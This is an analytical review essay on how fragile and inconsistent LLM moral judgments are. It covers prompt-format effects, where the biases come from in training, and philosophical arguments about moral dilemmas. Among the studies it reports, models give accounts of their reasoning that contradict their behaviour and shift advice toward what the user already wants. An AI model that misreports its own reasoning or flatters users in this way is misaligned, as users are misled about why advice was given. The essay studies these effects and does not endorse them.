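On the forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 on 2,939 of these posts, which another model had rewritten in eleven ways. The four models judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault.

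Trivial edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is no more than chance would produce, since 4–13% of verdicts changed when the models judged the same text again. Changes to the point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts. Retelling the story in the third person, with the narrator as "the main person", altered 27.3%, and even a first-person version without the forum's jargon altered 21.3%.

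Viewpoint can matter morally. A narrator who describes his own behaviour also shows how he feels about it, and a retelling by someone else may make his intentions less vivid. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their rewrites may alter such details. The rewrites also changed the questions. The first-person rewrite ended with "Am I at fault?", and a driver who skids on ice into a parked car may be at fault without being an asshole.

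It is also hard to say how much of the 24.3% comes from viewpoint, because changing only the format had about as large an effect. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving identical instructions into the system message, where developers usually put a model's general instructions, changed 22.5%. This move changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, although repeating the same question changed only 3.9%. For Claude 3.7, the move changed 11% of verdicts and repetition changed 6.2%.

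Removing all the instructions caused the largest change. When the models received only the post and could reply however they liked, 55% of the verdicts differed from the original ones. The share that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of replies gave no verdict. But the models were no longer answering the same question. A friend who hears the story may offer sympathy and practical advice, then judge much more harshly if asked directly who was to blame. Sorting the free replies into verdicts also added error, since two human readers agreed on the exact category only 66.1% of the time.

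### Social pressure

In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," all three blamed him. Across all the posts, such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, and adding that other people had criticised the narrator raised it by up to 4.3 points.

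The man's confidence didn't help him, which suggests that the models weren't simply flattering their users. Perhaps they treated it as a sign that he wouldn't listen, which would be a reason to think slightly worse of him. That is a weak reason to reverse a verdict, but it is relevant, unlike the order of two options. Other people's criticism is also some evidence, since they may know things that the post leaves out.

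In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested five families of models on trolley-style choices about whom to save, questions that test for social stereotypes, and everyday dilemmas. They presented each scenario without a cue, then with a short cue toward option A, and then with a matching cue toward option B. On average, the cues moved the models' choices by 12 to 18 percentage points.

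The paired cues also revealed leanings that an ordinary test would miss. A model that picks A half the time without a cue looks neutral, but it is much easier to push toward A than toward B if a cue toward A raises that share to 75% and a cue toward B lowers it only to 45%. Blandfort and colleagues found this kind of asymmetry in about 40% of the seemingly neutral cases in the first two sets of questions. Some cues also backfired, moving the model away from the option they recommended. In 78% of the trials where that happened, the model's own account conflicted with its behaviour, typically because it recognised the cue but denied that it had made any difference. So asking a model whether it changed its mind for a good reason is unlikely to establish whether it did.

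People who ask for advice often mention what they would like to do. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas. In some, the user said "I think I should" or "I think I should not" take the action in question. The models answered in free text, and another model rated their final advice from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do). GPT-5.4 Pro and two Gemini models shifted toward the user's view by 0.04 to 0.13 on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 did not shift significantly. These average shifts are small, but shifts in single cases reached 1.5. The models that shifted more also wrote more passages justifying what the user already wanted, so their arguments changed as well as their advice.

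### New facts and the order of reasons

A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on every test so far but would be a bad adviser, so Tennant and colleagues also tested whether models respond to things that ought to matter. They had another model invent a new circumstance that counted against the advice the first had just given. In everyday dilemmas, all four models moved away from their original advice, by as much as 0.66. Adding small talk about the weather had no effect.

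Claude Opus 4.6 was the least responsive. In dilemmas that an AI system might face, new reasons in favour of acting moved it by only 0.15 on average, though it still responded to new reasons against acting. It could be failing to take the reasons for acting into account, or following a settled policy of caution in risky situations. The rating can't distinguish the two because it measures how far a model moved, not how far it should have moved.

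The same conversations each included a reason for acting and a reason against it, and Tennant and colleagues varied which came first. In 13–22% of cases, depending on the model, changing the order changed whether the model recommended the act. When the user gave both reasons in one message, order had no significant effect on average. When the user gave one reason, got the model's reply and then gave the other, the models tended to favor whichever reason came last.

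Some of these reversals may be noise, since Tennant and colleagues did not repeat the conversations to see how often the advice would have changed anyway. But noise wouldn't consistently favour the later reason. When a user raises a reason after hearing the model's advice, the model might also treat it as a hint about what the user wants. A human adviser could make the same inference, but she would learn about the user's wishes from it, not about the merits of the act.

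### Format effects and unsettled judgments

Sonnet 4.5's individual yes-no answers were almost useless for measuring its stance, but the stance was easy to measure in other ways. Huang had each model rate how acceptable both courses of action were, using 24 versions of the question with different scales and wordings, and took the difference between the two average ratings as the model's stance. Sonnet 4.5's ratings of the dilemmas stayed close to the average of all the configurations. In every configuration, the stance varied fairly little between versions of the rating question, typically by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale two units long.

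Huang also asked the models to say in their own words what they would do, instead of choosing "yes", "no" or a letter. Separate models then classified the replies. Two of these classifiers, from different companies, agreed that the model had committed to a course of action in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and they never disagreed about which course it had chosen. The results had a median correlation of 0.87 with both the ratings and the balanced yes-no answers. Three quite different methods therefore found much the same stance, which would be surprising if the models had none.

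So a large format effect says little about which side a model favours. It may say something about how strongly. Huang fits the answers with this formula:

P = σ((θ ± m) / s), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

P is the probability of favouring the act, θ is the model's stance on it from −1 to 1, m is the strength of the push from the format, and s is how gradually the answers change from one side to the other. The push is added in one version of the question and subtracted in the other. With m = 0.2 and s = 0.2, an undecided model (θ = 0) favours the act in 73% of its answers to one version and 27% of its answers to the other. For a model that strongly favours the act (θ = 0.8), the figures are 99% and 95%. The push is equally strong in both cases, but it reverses the model's usual answer only when the model has no firm view.

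People show the same pattern. The order in which they see the cases changes their verdict on diverting a trolley much more than their verdict on pushing someone in front of it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results also fit this pattern, as their rewrites overturned 54% of verdicts that nobody was at fault but only 8.9% of verdicts that the other party was at fault.

The formula also shows why a low bias score can mislead. Gemini 3 Flash seemed to have little format bias, but it was close to undecided on only three of the dilemmas. The fit suggests that it has sizeable biases toward the word "no" and toward the first option, which rarely had a chance to change its answers. GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning off was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no bias toward a word or a position, which is much better evidence of robustness.

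A shift that remains in free-text answers needs a different explanation, because there are no labels or printed options to influence the model. The clearest example comes from Tennant and colleagues' conversations, in which the user presents a dilemma with two reasons and the model answers in its own words. Changing only the order of the reasons still reverses the advice in a noticeable share of cases. This is evidence that the judgment itself is unsettled, at least on those questions.

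A reversed answer here isn't evidence that the model has no values, because Tennant and colleagues chose dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree. Reversals would cast doubt on a model's values as a whole only if they also appeared on questions where most people are sure of the answer.

### What reasoning changes

Letting a model reason before it answers removes much of the surface bias. Huang found that substantial reasoning shrank the gap by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5 and by about 0.3 each for Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5. But requesting reasoning may have no effect. At the low setting, Sonnet 5 wrote no reasoning in 99.1% of trials, so a comparison of "low" with "off" would mostly have compared two sets of answers given without reasoning.

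The benefits of reasoning are also uneven. At its highest setting, Sonnet 4.6 lost nearly all of its pull toward the last option (from −0.13 to −0.02) but kept its pull toward a word. As Luna's reasoning increased, its ordinary gap hardly changed, but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then to +0.22, an improvement that the usual test would have missed. On Elkins and Chun's negation test, Grok 4.1 Fast scored lower with reasoning than without it in five of seven subject areas, but its score on questions about war rose from 0 to 0.57.

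Blandfort and colleagues found that reasoning weakened the effect of a user's stated preference and of emotional appeals, but sharply strengthened the effect of example answers placed in the prompt, both in the choices about whom to save and in the questions about stereotypes. A model that thinks carefully about what the examples have in common may follow them more faithfully, which is useful if they show how to do the task but harmful if they are slanted.

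Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and 19.4% of the models' verdicts still changed with the format of the request. When a model rechecked its conclusion under all three formats, its verdicts agreed across them only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never rechecked. Different models tended to recheck the same posts, which suggests that they rechecked when the case was hard, so rechecking itself probably didn't make the verdicts less consistent.

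All four models in Tennant and colleagues' conversations had reasoning turned on, but the order in which the user gave the two reasons still changed their advice.

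## Where a model's coherence and incoherence come from

People don't share Claude Sonnet 4.5's habit of answering "no" to almost everything, so the model probably didn't learn it by imitating them. The source of the tendency to favour inaction is less clear, because people have it too, though less strongly than the models that Cheung and colleagues tested.

Three hypotheses cover most of the possibilities. A model may have absorbed its values from human text in pretraining. Developers may have instilled them in post-training, whether or not they meant to. Or the model may have no settled values, and its apparent leanings may come from the format of each question. The hypotheses make different predictions:

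| Hypothesis | Biases that people share | Biases that people lack | Topics on which people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed from human text | Present in the base model, at roughly human strength | Rare | Less coherent than other topics, even in the base model |
| Instilled in post-training | Appear or change in post-training | Can appear in post-training | Depends on the replies that developers reward |
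| No settled values | Appear only where the format happens to favour them | Common, and different in each format | No less coherent than other topics |

Different hypotheses may be true of different leanings, since a model could get its view of murder from human text and its caution from post-training. The last row is less firm than the other two, because a model with no values of its own could still have learned which opinions nearly everyone holds.

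We learn very little about where a model's moral judgments come from by finding that they resemble people's. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) gave the same 60 scenarios to 30 people and two old GPT-3.5 models. Like the people, both models were more willing to sacrifice someone from a distance than by pushing him off a footbridge, and the difference was much larger in the later model. Garcia and colleagues suggest that developers train newer models to give socially accepted answers. But the models could also have learned the distinction from the many published discussions of trolley problems. Both had gone through post-training, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

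### Before and after post-training

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 before and after post-training. They compared the base model, the chat model, and Centaur, a version of Llama further trained on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chat model showed strong omission and yes-no biases, while the base model and Centaur did not.

Centaur adds to the before-and-after comparison because it should also have the biases if any further training were enough to produce them. It also learned from records of people's choices, so its result counts as evidence against the idea that the chat model's omission bias is just carried over from human behaviour. However, Dolan's contrast concerns only *strong* biases, and Centaur might still have had a weaker one, about as large as people's.

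Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users thought a good chatbot should. He added that asking people to rate replies isn't enough to catch such problems. 404 Media quotes a similar warning from the paper about relying on the intuitions of laypeople and developers. Ratings might fail because a cautious "no" may look sensible whichever way the question is put, and someone who rates one reply at a time can't tell that the model would have given the opposite advice if the question had been reversed.

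The paper's abstract says only that the biases "likely arise from fine-tuning", which is a more cautious claim than Maier's. The caution is justified because Study 4 compares versions of a single model family from 2024, and some of a base model's replies may have little to do with the dilemma. Such replies can make a base model seem less biased than it is. If half of its replies were effectively coin tosses, a 20-point gap between the "yes" and "no" versions would shrink to 10 points.

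Post-training seems to have had a better effect in the ladder test by Ajayi and colleagues. The share of win-rate curves that never fell as the outcome improved was 10.1% in the base version of GLM-4.5 and 79.5% in the post-trained version with reasoning off.

But Ajayi and colleagues scored the two versions differently. For the post-trained model, they counted replies in both orders at a temperature of zero. If the model gives the same reply every time at that setting, its win rate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so neighbouring rungs will often tie, and a tie counts as a pass. For the base model, they used the probabilities of the possible answers, which are almost never exactly equal. If these went into the curves unrounded, a drop from 0.031 to 0.030 would make a curve fail, whereas counting replies would have produced a flat line of zeros, which passes.

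The other measures suggest that this explains much of the gap:

| Measure | GLM-4.5 base | GLM-4.5 post-trained, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Curves that never fell | 10.1% | 79.5% |
| Fit of the best curve with no reversals (R²) | 0.964 | 0.957 |
| Curves with a significant upward trend | 87.4% | 79.1% |
| Score for predicting held-out choices | 79.4% | 94.2% |
| The same score with the rungs shuffled | 59.2% | 69.8% |

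An R² of 0.964 means that a curve that only rises or only falls accounts for about 96% of the variation in win rates, so the base model's dips must mostly have been small. R² is the same whether the curve rises or falls, and an appendix to the paper describes the base model's trend as strong but in the wrong direction. That is hard to reconcile with the 87.4%, which comes from a test that counts only upward trends. In the last two rows, knowing the rung helps by about 20 points for the base model and 24 for the post-trained one. Post-training may well have made GLM-4.5 more coherent, but probably by much less than the headline figures suggest.

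Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached the opposite conclusion about post-training. They used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and measured, among other things, how similar a model's answers were to related questions on one topic, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. Their score is 0 for identical answers and reaches about 0.46 when a model switches completely between two options. On controversial American topics, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model averaged 0.19 and its base model 0.12. The people in the study averaged 0.29. Base models in other families were also more consistent than their chat versions. (The paper is unclear about whether Llama 3 fits the pattern for paraphrases of a single question.)

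This score has a different weakness, because it measures how far the answer probabilities move, not whether the most likely answer changes. Suppose a base model supports euthanasia with a probability of 0.55 on one question and 0.45 on the next, while a chat model goes from 0.95 to 0.05. Both have reversed their usual answer, but the base model scores about 0.04 and the chat model about 0.38, where lower means more consistent. A model that hardly leans either way will therefore look very consistent. People look less consistent than they are, because Moore and colleagues had to treat each person's answer as a certainty.

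Weak leanings could therefore explain both results. A model whose probabilities fluctuate slightly can fail a test that rejects a curve for any dip, yet score well on a test that measures the size of the fluctuations. A fair comparison would score both versions the same way and count reversals separately from the strength of the leaning.

### Exchanging the fine-tuning data

A bias that appears only after post-training may still depend on pretraining, so even a fair before-and-after comparison would not fully show where the bias came from. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, starting with two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had published the training data. The scores below run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means a bias in the same direction as people usually show.

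| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, base | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect (overvaluing a sure outcome) | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Belief bias is letting how plausible a conclusion is affect whether one judges the argument logically valid. Both fine-tuned models showed a lot of it, sometimes in opposite directions, while the base models showed little. Anyone who saw only these figures would probably blame the fine-tuning data.

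To check, Itzhak and colleagues swapped the datasets, so that each base model also learned from the other's examples. They trained every combination with three random seeds and measured 32 biases, including the framing effect and status quo bias, which is closely related to omission bias.

One base model might have a status quo score of 0.30 after training on the first dataset and 0.26 after the second, while the other base model scores 0.05 and 0.09. Changing the dataset would then move the score by 0.04, but changing the base model would move it by 0.25 or 0.17, so the base model would matter more. Itzhak and colleagues made this comparison for the whole pattern of biases at once. Models that shared a base had more similar biases than models that shared a dataset, and the random seed made only a modest difference. They found the same result in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other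 developers had fine-tuned on two common datasets.

A bias can therefore depend on the base model even when it is almost invisible there, which Itzhak and colleagues call a latent bias. This possibility weakens the conclusion from Study 4, because Llama's pretraining may have left a disposition toward caution that chat training brought out and Centaur's training did not. Ajayi and colleagues describe a related view, associated with Murray Shanahan and others, that pretraining teaches a model many characters and a conversation makes it play one of them. If that is right, the cautious adviser could be a character learned from human text that post-training only made the default.

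The experiment is limited because the biases it tested were not specifically moral and the models are small and old. OLMo and T5 also differ in design, not only in the text they learned from. The researchers fine-tuned these two by training a small set of added weights, which takes less compute but may preserve more of the base model's behaviour than full training would. The Llama 2 and Mistral versions had gone through full training, so this can't be the whole explanation. The main experiment also used only example replies, whereas Maier blames a process that relies on people's ratings.

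### Whether models copy the contradictions in their training text

A model that learns values from human text might also learn the contradictions in that text. Ajayi and colleagues suggest this could explain why their results varied by topic. With reasoning off, an average of 38% of curves about personal freedom and 40% of those about religion never fell, compared with 68% for life and species. With reasoning on, the figure for life and species rose to 89%, while the other two hardly changed. People argue a great deal about religion and freedom, so the incoherence on these topics may be an accurate reflection of human text rather than a failure of the model.

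The evidence for this is very thin. Of the 100 ladders, one was about religion, three were about personal freedom and four were about life and species. A single ladder gives 30 curves per model, all using the same seven statements, so one badly written statement could distort all 30 curves. GPT-5.4 passed two of its religion curves (7%) without reasoning and three (10%) with it. US politics would be a much better test, since it had 29 ladders and Americans disagree about it at least as much as about religion, but it was not one of the two weakest topics.

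If shared text caused the problem, different models should also be weakest on the same topics. Opus 4.6 was weakest on religion and human-AI romance, while Mistral Small was weakest on personal freedom.

Ajayi and colleagues are wrong to argue that mere noise would have affected all topics equally, because noise matters most when a choice is close. If a model always prefers saving many lives to whatever the outside statement offers, its curve is flat at 100% and passes however erratic the model is about smaller things. This alone could put life and species at the top.

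Disagreement between writers also doesn't necessarily produce dips. Suppose a model reproduces a population of writers who all want more religious freedom but disagree about how much it matters compared with prosperity. Each writer's curve never falls, so their average can't fall either. Copying would produce a dip only if the writers disagreed about which version of the outcome is better. They may well disagree in that way about religion, but that is a more specific claim than saying the topic is contested.

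Moore and colleagues' data allow a better test because they cover 28 controversial American topics and include base models. The Llama 3 chat model's inconsistency score was about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum, and 0 on women's rights. People's scores also varied by topic, from 0 to 0.44. If the chat model had simply copied this variation from text, the base model should show it at least as clearly. But the base model scored about 0.2 on euthanasia and 0.1 on women's rights, and its scores across all topics were between 0.07 and 0.20.

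The two topics come in the same order, so pretraining may have supplied a faint version of the pattern, which a base model's weak leanings would make harder to detect. But the strong, humanlike version appeared only after post-training. Developers may have caused it without any copying from humans, for instance by training the model to present both sides on euthanasia but to endorse women's rights.

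### Whether incoherence comes from blending coherent people

Another suggestion is that the writers were coherent as individuals and that mixing them together produced the incoherence. This can certainly happen. Suppose three people rank three wrongs, with the worst first:

- Ann: A, B, C
- Ben: B, C, A
- Cara: C, A, B

Two of the three people think A is worse than B, two think B is worse than C, and two think C is worse than A. The majority's judgments form a cycle, although no one person's judgments do. A model that imitated one of the three at random for each question would reproduce the cycle, agreeing with each majority 67% of the time.

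In the transitivity tests by Wasson and colleagues, this kind of blend would fail the single-ranking test, because no ranking agrees with all three majorities, but pass the mixture test, because it is a mixture of rankings. The models more often did the reverse. Of the 60 sets of choices, 36 passed the single-ranking test and 13 passed the mixture test, so at least 23 fitted a single ranking but no mixture. The 47 sets that failed the mixture test can't have come from a faithful blend of people with coherent rankings, whatever the proportions.

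But a model might also exaggerate the majorities it learned. Suppose 75% of writers think A is worse than B, 75% think B is worse than C, and 60% think A is worse than C. A mixture of rankings can produce these figures. Now suppose the model is sampled at half the temperature, which squares the odds and makes it more decisive than its sources. Odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1, and 1.5 to 1 become 2.25 to 1, so the figures are now 90%, 90% and 69%. These still fit the ranking A, B, C, but a mixture of rankings can no longer produce them, because two figures of 90% would require at least 80% for A being worse than C.

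An exaggerated blend would therefore show the pattern the models showed most often. This version of the idea is hard to test because undoing the exaggeration means pulling the choices back toward 50%, and any set of choices will fit a mixture if a researcher pulls it far enough.

### Why larger models' preferences converge

Models that learned from the same writers might also agree with one another, and Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models do. They compared the fitted utilities of each pair of models using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of utilities are proportional and near 0 when they are unrelated. Similarity increased substantially with the models' scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, across different families of models. As scores rose, utilities also varied less among models with similar scores.

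Mazeika and colleagues hypothesise that models' evaluations become more alike because the models are pretrained on overlapping data. They point out that large models' internal representations of the world tend to converge as the models grow, and evaluations may do the same. But shared post-training methods could have the same effect. Most developers use similar techniques to make a helpful and harmless assistant, and some widely used training datasets consist of replies from another company's chatbot.

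Part of the convergence may also be an effect of measurement. Smaller models answer less consistently, so their fitted utilities contain more noise, which lowers the correlation between them. Suppose two small models have the same underlying preferences, but these account for only half of the variation in their measured utilities. The correlation between those utilities will be about 0.5. For two large models with the same preferences and 90% of the variation accounted for, it will be about 0.9. The higher correlation would look like convergence even though only the amount of noise had changed.

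Comparing base models from different developers, with a correction for noise, would help separate these explanations. If the base models' utilities already agree as closely as those of the finished assistants, shared post-training can't be the main cause of the agreement.

### Following stances through training

Post-training can push different models toward the same opinions. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, observed this in four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3. They trained each model on example replies from one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, while Alpaca contains artificially generated instructions for ordinary tasks and replies to them.

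The researchers saved a copy of the model every 100 or 500 training steps and later gave each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each copy wrote five replies to each question. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each reply was to be supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

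The models' stances changed early in training and depended on the dataset. When the smaller Llama model trained on WildChat, the probability of a neutral reply about immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak after 9% of the training. With Alpaca, that probability rose by 0.01, while the probability of a supportive reply rose by 0.15. The smaller Qwen model also became more neutral with WildChat and more supportive with Alpaca. Bhatia and colleagues think the neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. A developer who trains on WildChat may therefore adopt another company's policy on immigration without choosing it.

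In the next stage, preference optimisation, a model learns from pairs of replies, one marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues tried three methods on a standard dataset and concluded that this stage rarely changes the stances set in the first stage. They attribute this to the better and worse replies usually expressing the same values. If both replies support immigration, the training rewards whatever makes one of them better, such as clarity, and does little to change the model's stance. When the researchers built an artificial dataset in which the two replies clearly differed in values, preference optimisation did change the models' stances, and the result depended on the method.

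The changes with the standard dataset weren't all small, though. The probability of a neutral reply fell by between 0.05 and 0.24 in all nine combinations of three methods and three topics. One method raised support for action on climate change by 0.27, which is more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration. So this stage seems to make models somewhat more willing to take sides.

These results complicate Maier's explanation of the omission and yes-no biases. He attributes them to training that depends on people's judgments of replies, but earlier training on example replies may already have produced much of both biases. Study 4 can't separate the two effects, because Llama's chat model had gone through both stages.

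The experiment also resembles the exchange of datasets by Itzhak and colleagues, since it combines two families of base models with two datasets. The dataset mattered most here, whereas Itzhak and colleagues found that the base model mattered most for cognitive biases. These findings may be compatible. The position in a reply about immigration is explicit, so a model can learn it directly from examples. A framing effect shows up only when someone compares answers to two versions of a question, and few training examples contain both. Ordinary fine-tuning data would then teach a model what to say about many topics but very little about being consistent. This is a guess, and testing it would require measuring stances and biases in the same models.

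Developers can also change a model's preferences deliberately. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on US census data. The model became less politically biased, and the change carried over to new scenarios. This shows that later training can overwrite a model's preferences, but it doesn't show that later training produced the original ones.

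### Which designs identify an origin

An experiment can identify the origin of a leaning only if it changes one part of a model's training and keeps the rest the same. Bhatia and colleagues did this for stances. When the same base model becomes neutral after training on one dataset and supportive after training on another, the data must be responsible. Itzhak and colleagues ran a similar experiment on cognitive biases, but they varied the whole base model, including its design. To show that human text causes the biases, researchers would have to pretrain the same model on different collections of text, which Itzhak and colleagues consider too expensive to be realistic.

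If both versions take the same test with the same scoring, Study 4 and the GLM-4.5 comparison can show when a habit becomes visible, but not whether post-training created the habit or revealed one that already existed. Topic patterns, resemblance to people and agreement between models are even weaker evidence, because each fits more than one of the hypotheses.

A better experiment on omission bias and yes-no bias would be fairly inexpensive. Researchers could train each of two small base models on each of two sets of chat data, then give the four resulting models the dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues in both wordings, with "yes" printed first in half of the trials. If the bias toward "no" depended on the chat data, developers could look for the examples responsible and remove them. If it depended on the base model, cleaning up the chat data would achieve little, and developers would have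 to train against the bias directly.

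## The case for preserving human moral inconsistency

People who want AI systems to preserve human moral inconsistency are mostly defending conflicts between values, such as loyalty to a colleague and honesty towards an employer, and the uncertainty that comes with them. Few people think a chatbot's advice should depend on which option the user mentions first, even though people's own judgments sometimes do. A model could keep the conflicts between values and still give the same judgment however the question is phrased.

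### When two promises conflict

Suppose Nadia promises to drive her brother to the airport on Friday evening, and promises a friend that she will look after his children that afternoon. The airline then moves the flight, and both men need her at three o'clock. She ought to keep each promise, but she can't keep both.

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in a 1965 essay, *Ethical consistency*, that when two obligations conflict, neither has to be an illusion. On his view, Nadia need not be confused if she still feels bound by both. He compares moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. If Nadia believes that the flight leaves at four and also that it leaves at six, one of her beliefs is false and she should drop it. If she wants to go swimming and also wants to sleep late, the clash doesn't show that either desire was a mistake. Williams thinks moral conflicts are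 like conflicts of desire in this respect. He also stressed that such conflicts are contingent, as Beirlaen points out in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*. Nadia's obligations clash because an airline changed its timetable, not because she reasoned badly.

If Nadia drives her brother, her promise to her friend still counts for something. She owes the friend an explanation and probably some help finding a babysitter, and it would be strange if she felt no regret. Williams calls what is left over a remainder. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) replies that a person can owe an apology without having done the wrong thing. Fives (2024) adds that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed. Both objections target the claim that Nadia does wrong whatever she does. An adviser can accept them and still tell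 her what she owes her friend. Advice that treated the matter as closed would leave that out.

Genuine dilemmas also cause trouble in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* sets out an argument that, applied to Nadia, goes like this:

1. She ought to drive her brother.
2. She ought to look after the children.
3. If she ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both.
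4. If she ought to do something, she can do it.

It follows that she can do both, which is false. Williams rejects step 3, the agglomeration principle. Beirlaen thinks this goes too far. If Nadia ought to post a letter and ought to phone her mother, and has time for both, then surely she ought to do both. He therefore keeps the principle only for cases where the person can do both things.

A second argument in the encyclopedia doesn't need step 3. Nadia can't both look after the children and drive her brother. If an obligation to do one thing is also an obligation to do whatever it requires, she ought not to drive him, so driving him is both obligatory and forbidden. The principles behind this argument are harder to give up, so anyone who believes in genuine dilemmas has to reject something that looks obvious.

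In "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980), Ruth Barcan Marcus defended the rules themselves. She defined a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. In a world where airlines never change their timetables and nothing else goes wrong, Nadia could keep both promises, so "keep your promises" is a consistent rule. A rule requiring her to be both at home and away from home at three o'clock every day would be inconsistent, because nobody could obey it in any world. According to a summary on PhilArchive, Marcus also thought guilt is still appropriate in a dilemma.

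McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, accepts the definition but says it doesn't help the person who has to choose. A defence lawyer must keep her client's secrets and be candid with the court. If the client lies under oath, she can't do both, even though she could in a world where clients never lie. People want a moral theory to tell them what to do, and a consistent set of rules may not do that.

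Marcus's point still matters for how researchers test models. A model that endorses both confidentiality and candour will sometimes give a verdict that goes against one of them. That alone doesn't show that its principles are confused or that it holds them insincerely.

### Contradictions as evidence

When someone's judgments about two cases seem to contradict each other, the cases may also differ in a relevant way that nobody has put into words yet. A developer who trains a model to treat the cases alike removes evidence of that difference from the model's judgments.

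In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) had people rate actions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). One group rated setting traps to kill stray cats in the neighbourhood −2.78 on average, while another rated setting traps to kill rats 1.24. Someone who thinks species makes no moral difference would call this a contradiction. Others would say that rats spread disease, or that a stray cat might be somebody's lost pet. Perhaps none of these reasons holds up and people simply prefer cats, but it would be a mistake to conclude that before examining the reasons.

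We may be able to tell which discrepancies are worth keeping by checking whether they persist when cases are presented in a different order. In trolley problems, pushing a man in front of a trolley seems worse than diverting the trolley towards him, and many philosophers think that the doctrine of double effect explains why. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, people rated pushing about 2 points worse than diverting when the diverting case came first, and about 1.3 points worse when it came second. Most of the gap was there in both orders, and that part could be evidence of a moral difference. The rest probably reflects what people happened to be thinking about.

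This argument doesn't justify preserving every stable discrepancy. Someone could defend a preference for one nationality's lives over another's by appealing to a difference that nobody has stated yet. If people have looked hard for such a difference and found nothing, prejudice becomes the better explanation.

### One adviser for very many people

Friends, relatives and priests give different advice about the same problem, so no single view of a contested question reaches everybody. A widely used chatbot could change that. Suppose 60 out of 100 human advisers would tell the man in the expenses case to report his colleague. A model that gave the same advice 95% of the time would turn divided opinion into near unanimity, even though no argument had settled the question.

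In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar apply John Rawls's idea of reasonable pluralism, in which reasonable people can disagree, to this problem. They surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as crowd workers' answers, and only 10 checked whether verdicts fell within a reasonable range. Snoswell and colleagues think most moral problems above a certain level of complexity have no correct answer to serve as a standard. Combining a population's judgments doesn't produce one either, because different methods give different results and the combined judgments may well be inconsistent. They would prefer models that avoid unreasonable verdicts and that users or communities can steer within those limits.

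They still expect a reasonable agent to treat morally similar situations alike, partly because other people can then predict what it will do. So reasonable pluralism lets a model choose among defensible views, but not switch between them without a reason.

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and others also argue that moral pluralism demands a new standard for AI systems deployed around the world. As Wasson and colleagues describe the proposal, a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments at once instead of one consistent set. In the expenses case, such a model could reason coherently either as someone who puts loyalty first or as someone who puts honesty first. Wasson and colleagues think their test for a mixture of rankings can measure this, but they add that a single ranking may be better in high-stakes settings where a protocol applies.

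Passing the mixture test wouldn't be enough. A model that picked one set of commitments at random in each conversation would pass, but the man might get an answer favoring loyalty on Monday and one favoring honesty on Tuesday. The model has to either choose based on something relevant, such as the user's beliefs or the institution's rules, or present more than one view. Most of the sets of choices that Wasson and colleagues collected failed the mixture test, so the inconsistency of current models isn't this kind of pluralism either.

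Giving the model a single view wouldn't remove conflicts between its users. McConnell describes two parents who have each promised their daughter a certain doll for her birthday, but the only shop in town has one left. Neither knows about the other. A utilitarian who considers only foreseeable consequences would advise each of them to buy it. So a chatbot could apply one theory perfectly and still give both parents advice that only one can follow.

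### Deciding too readily

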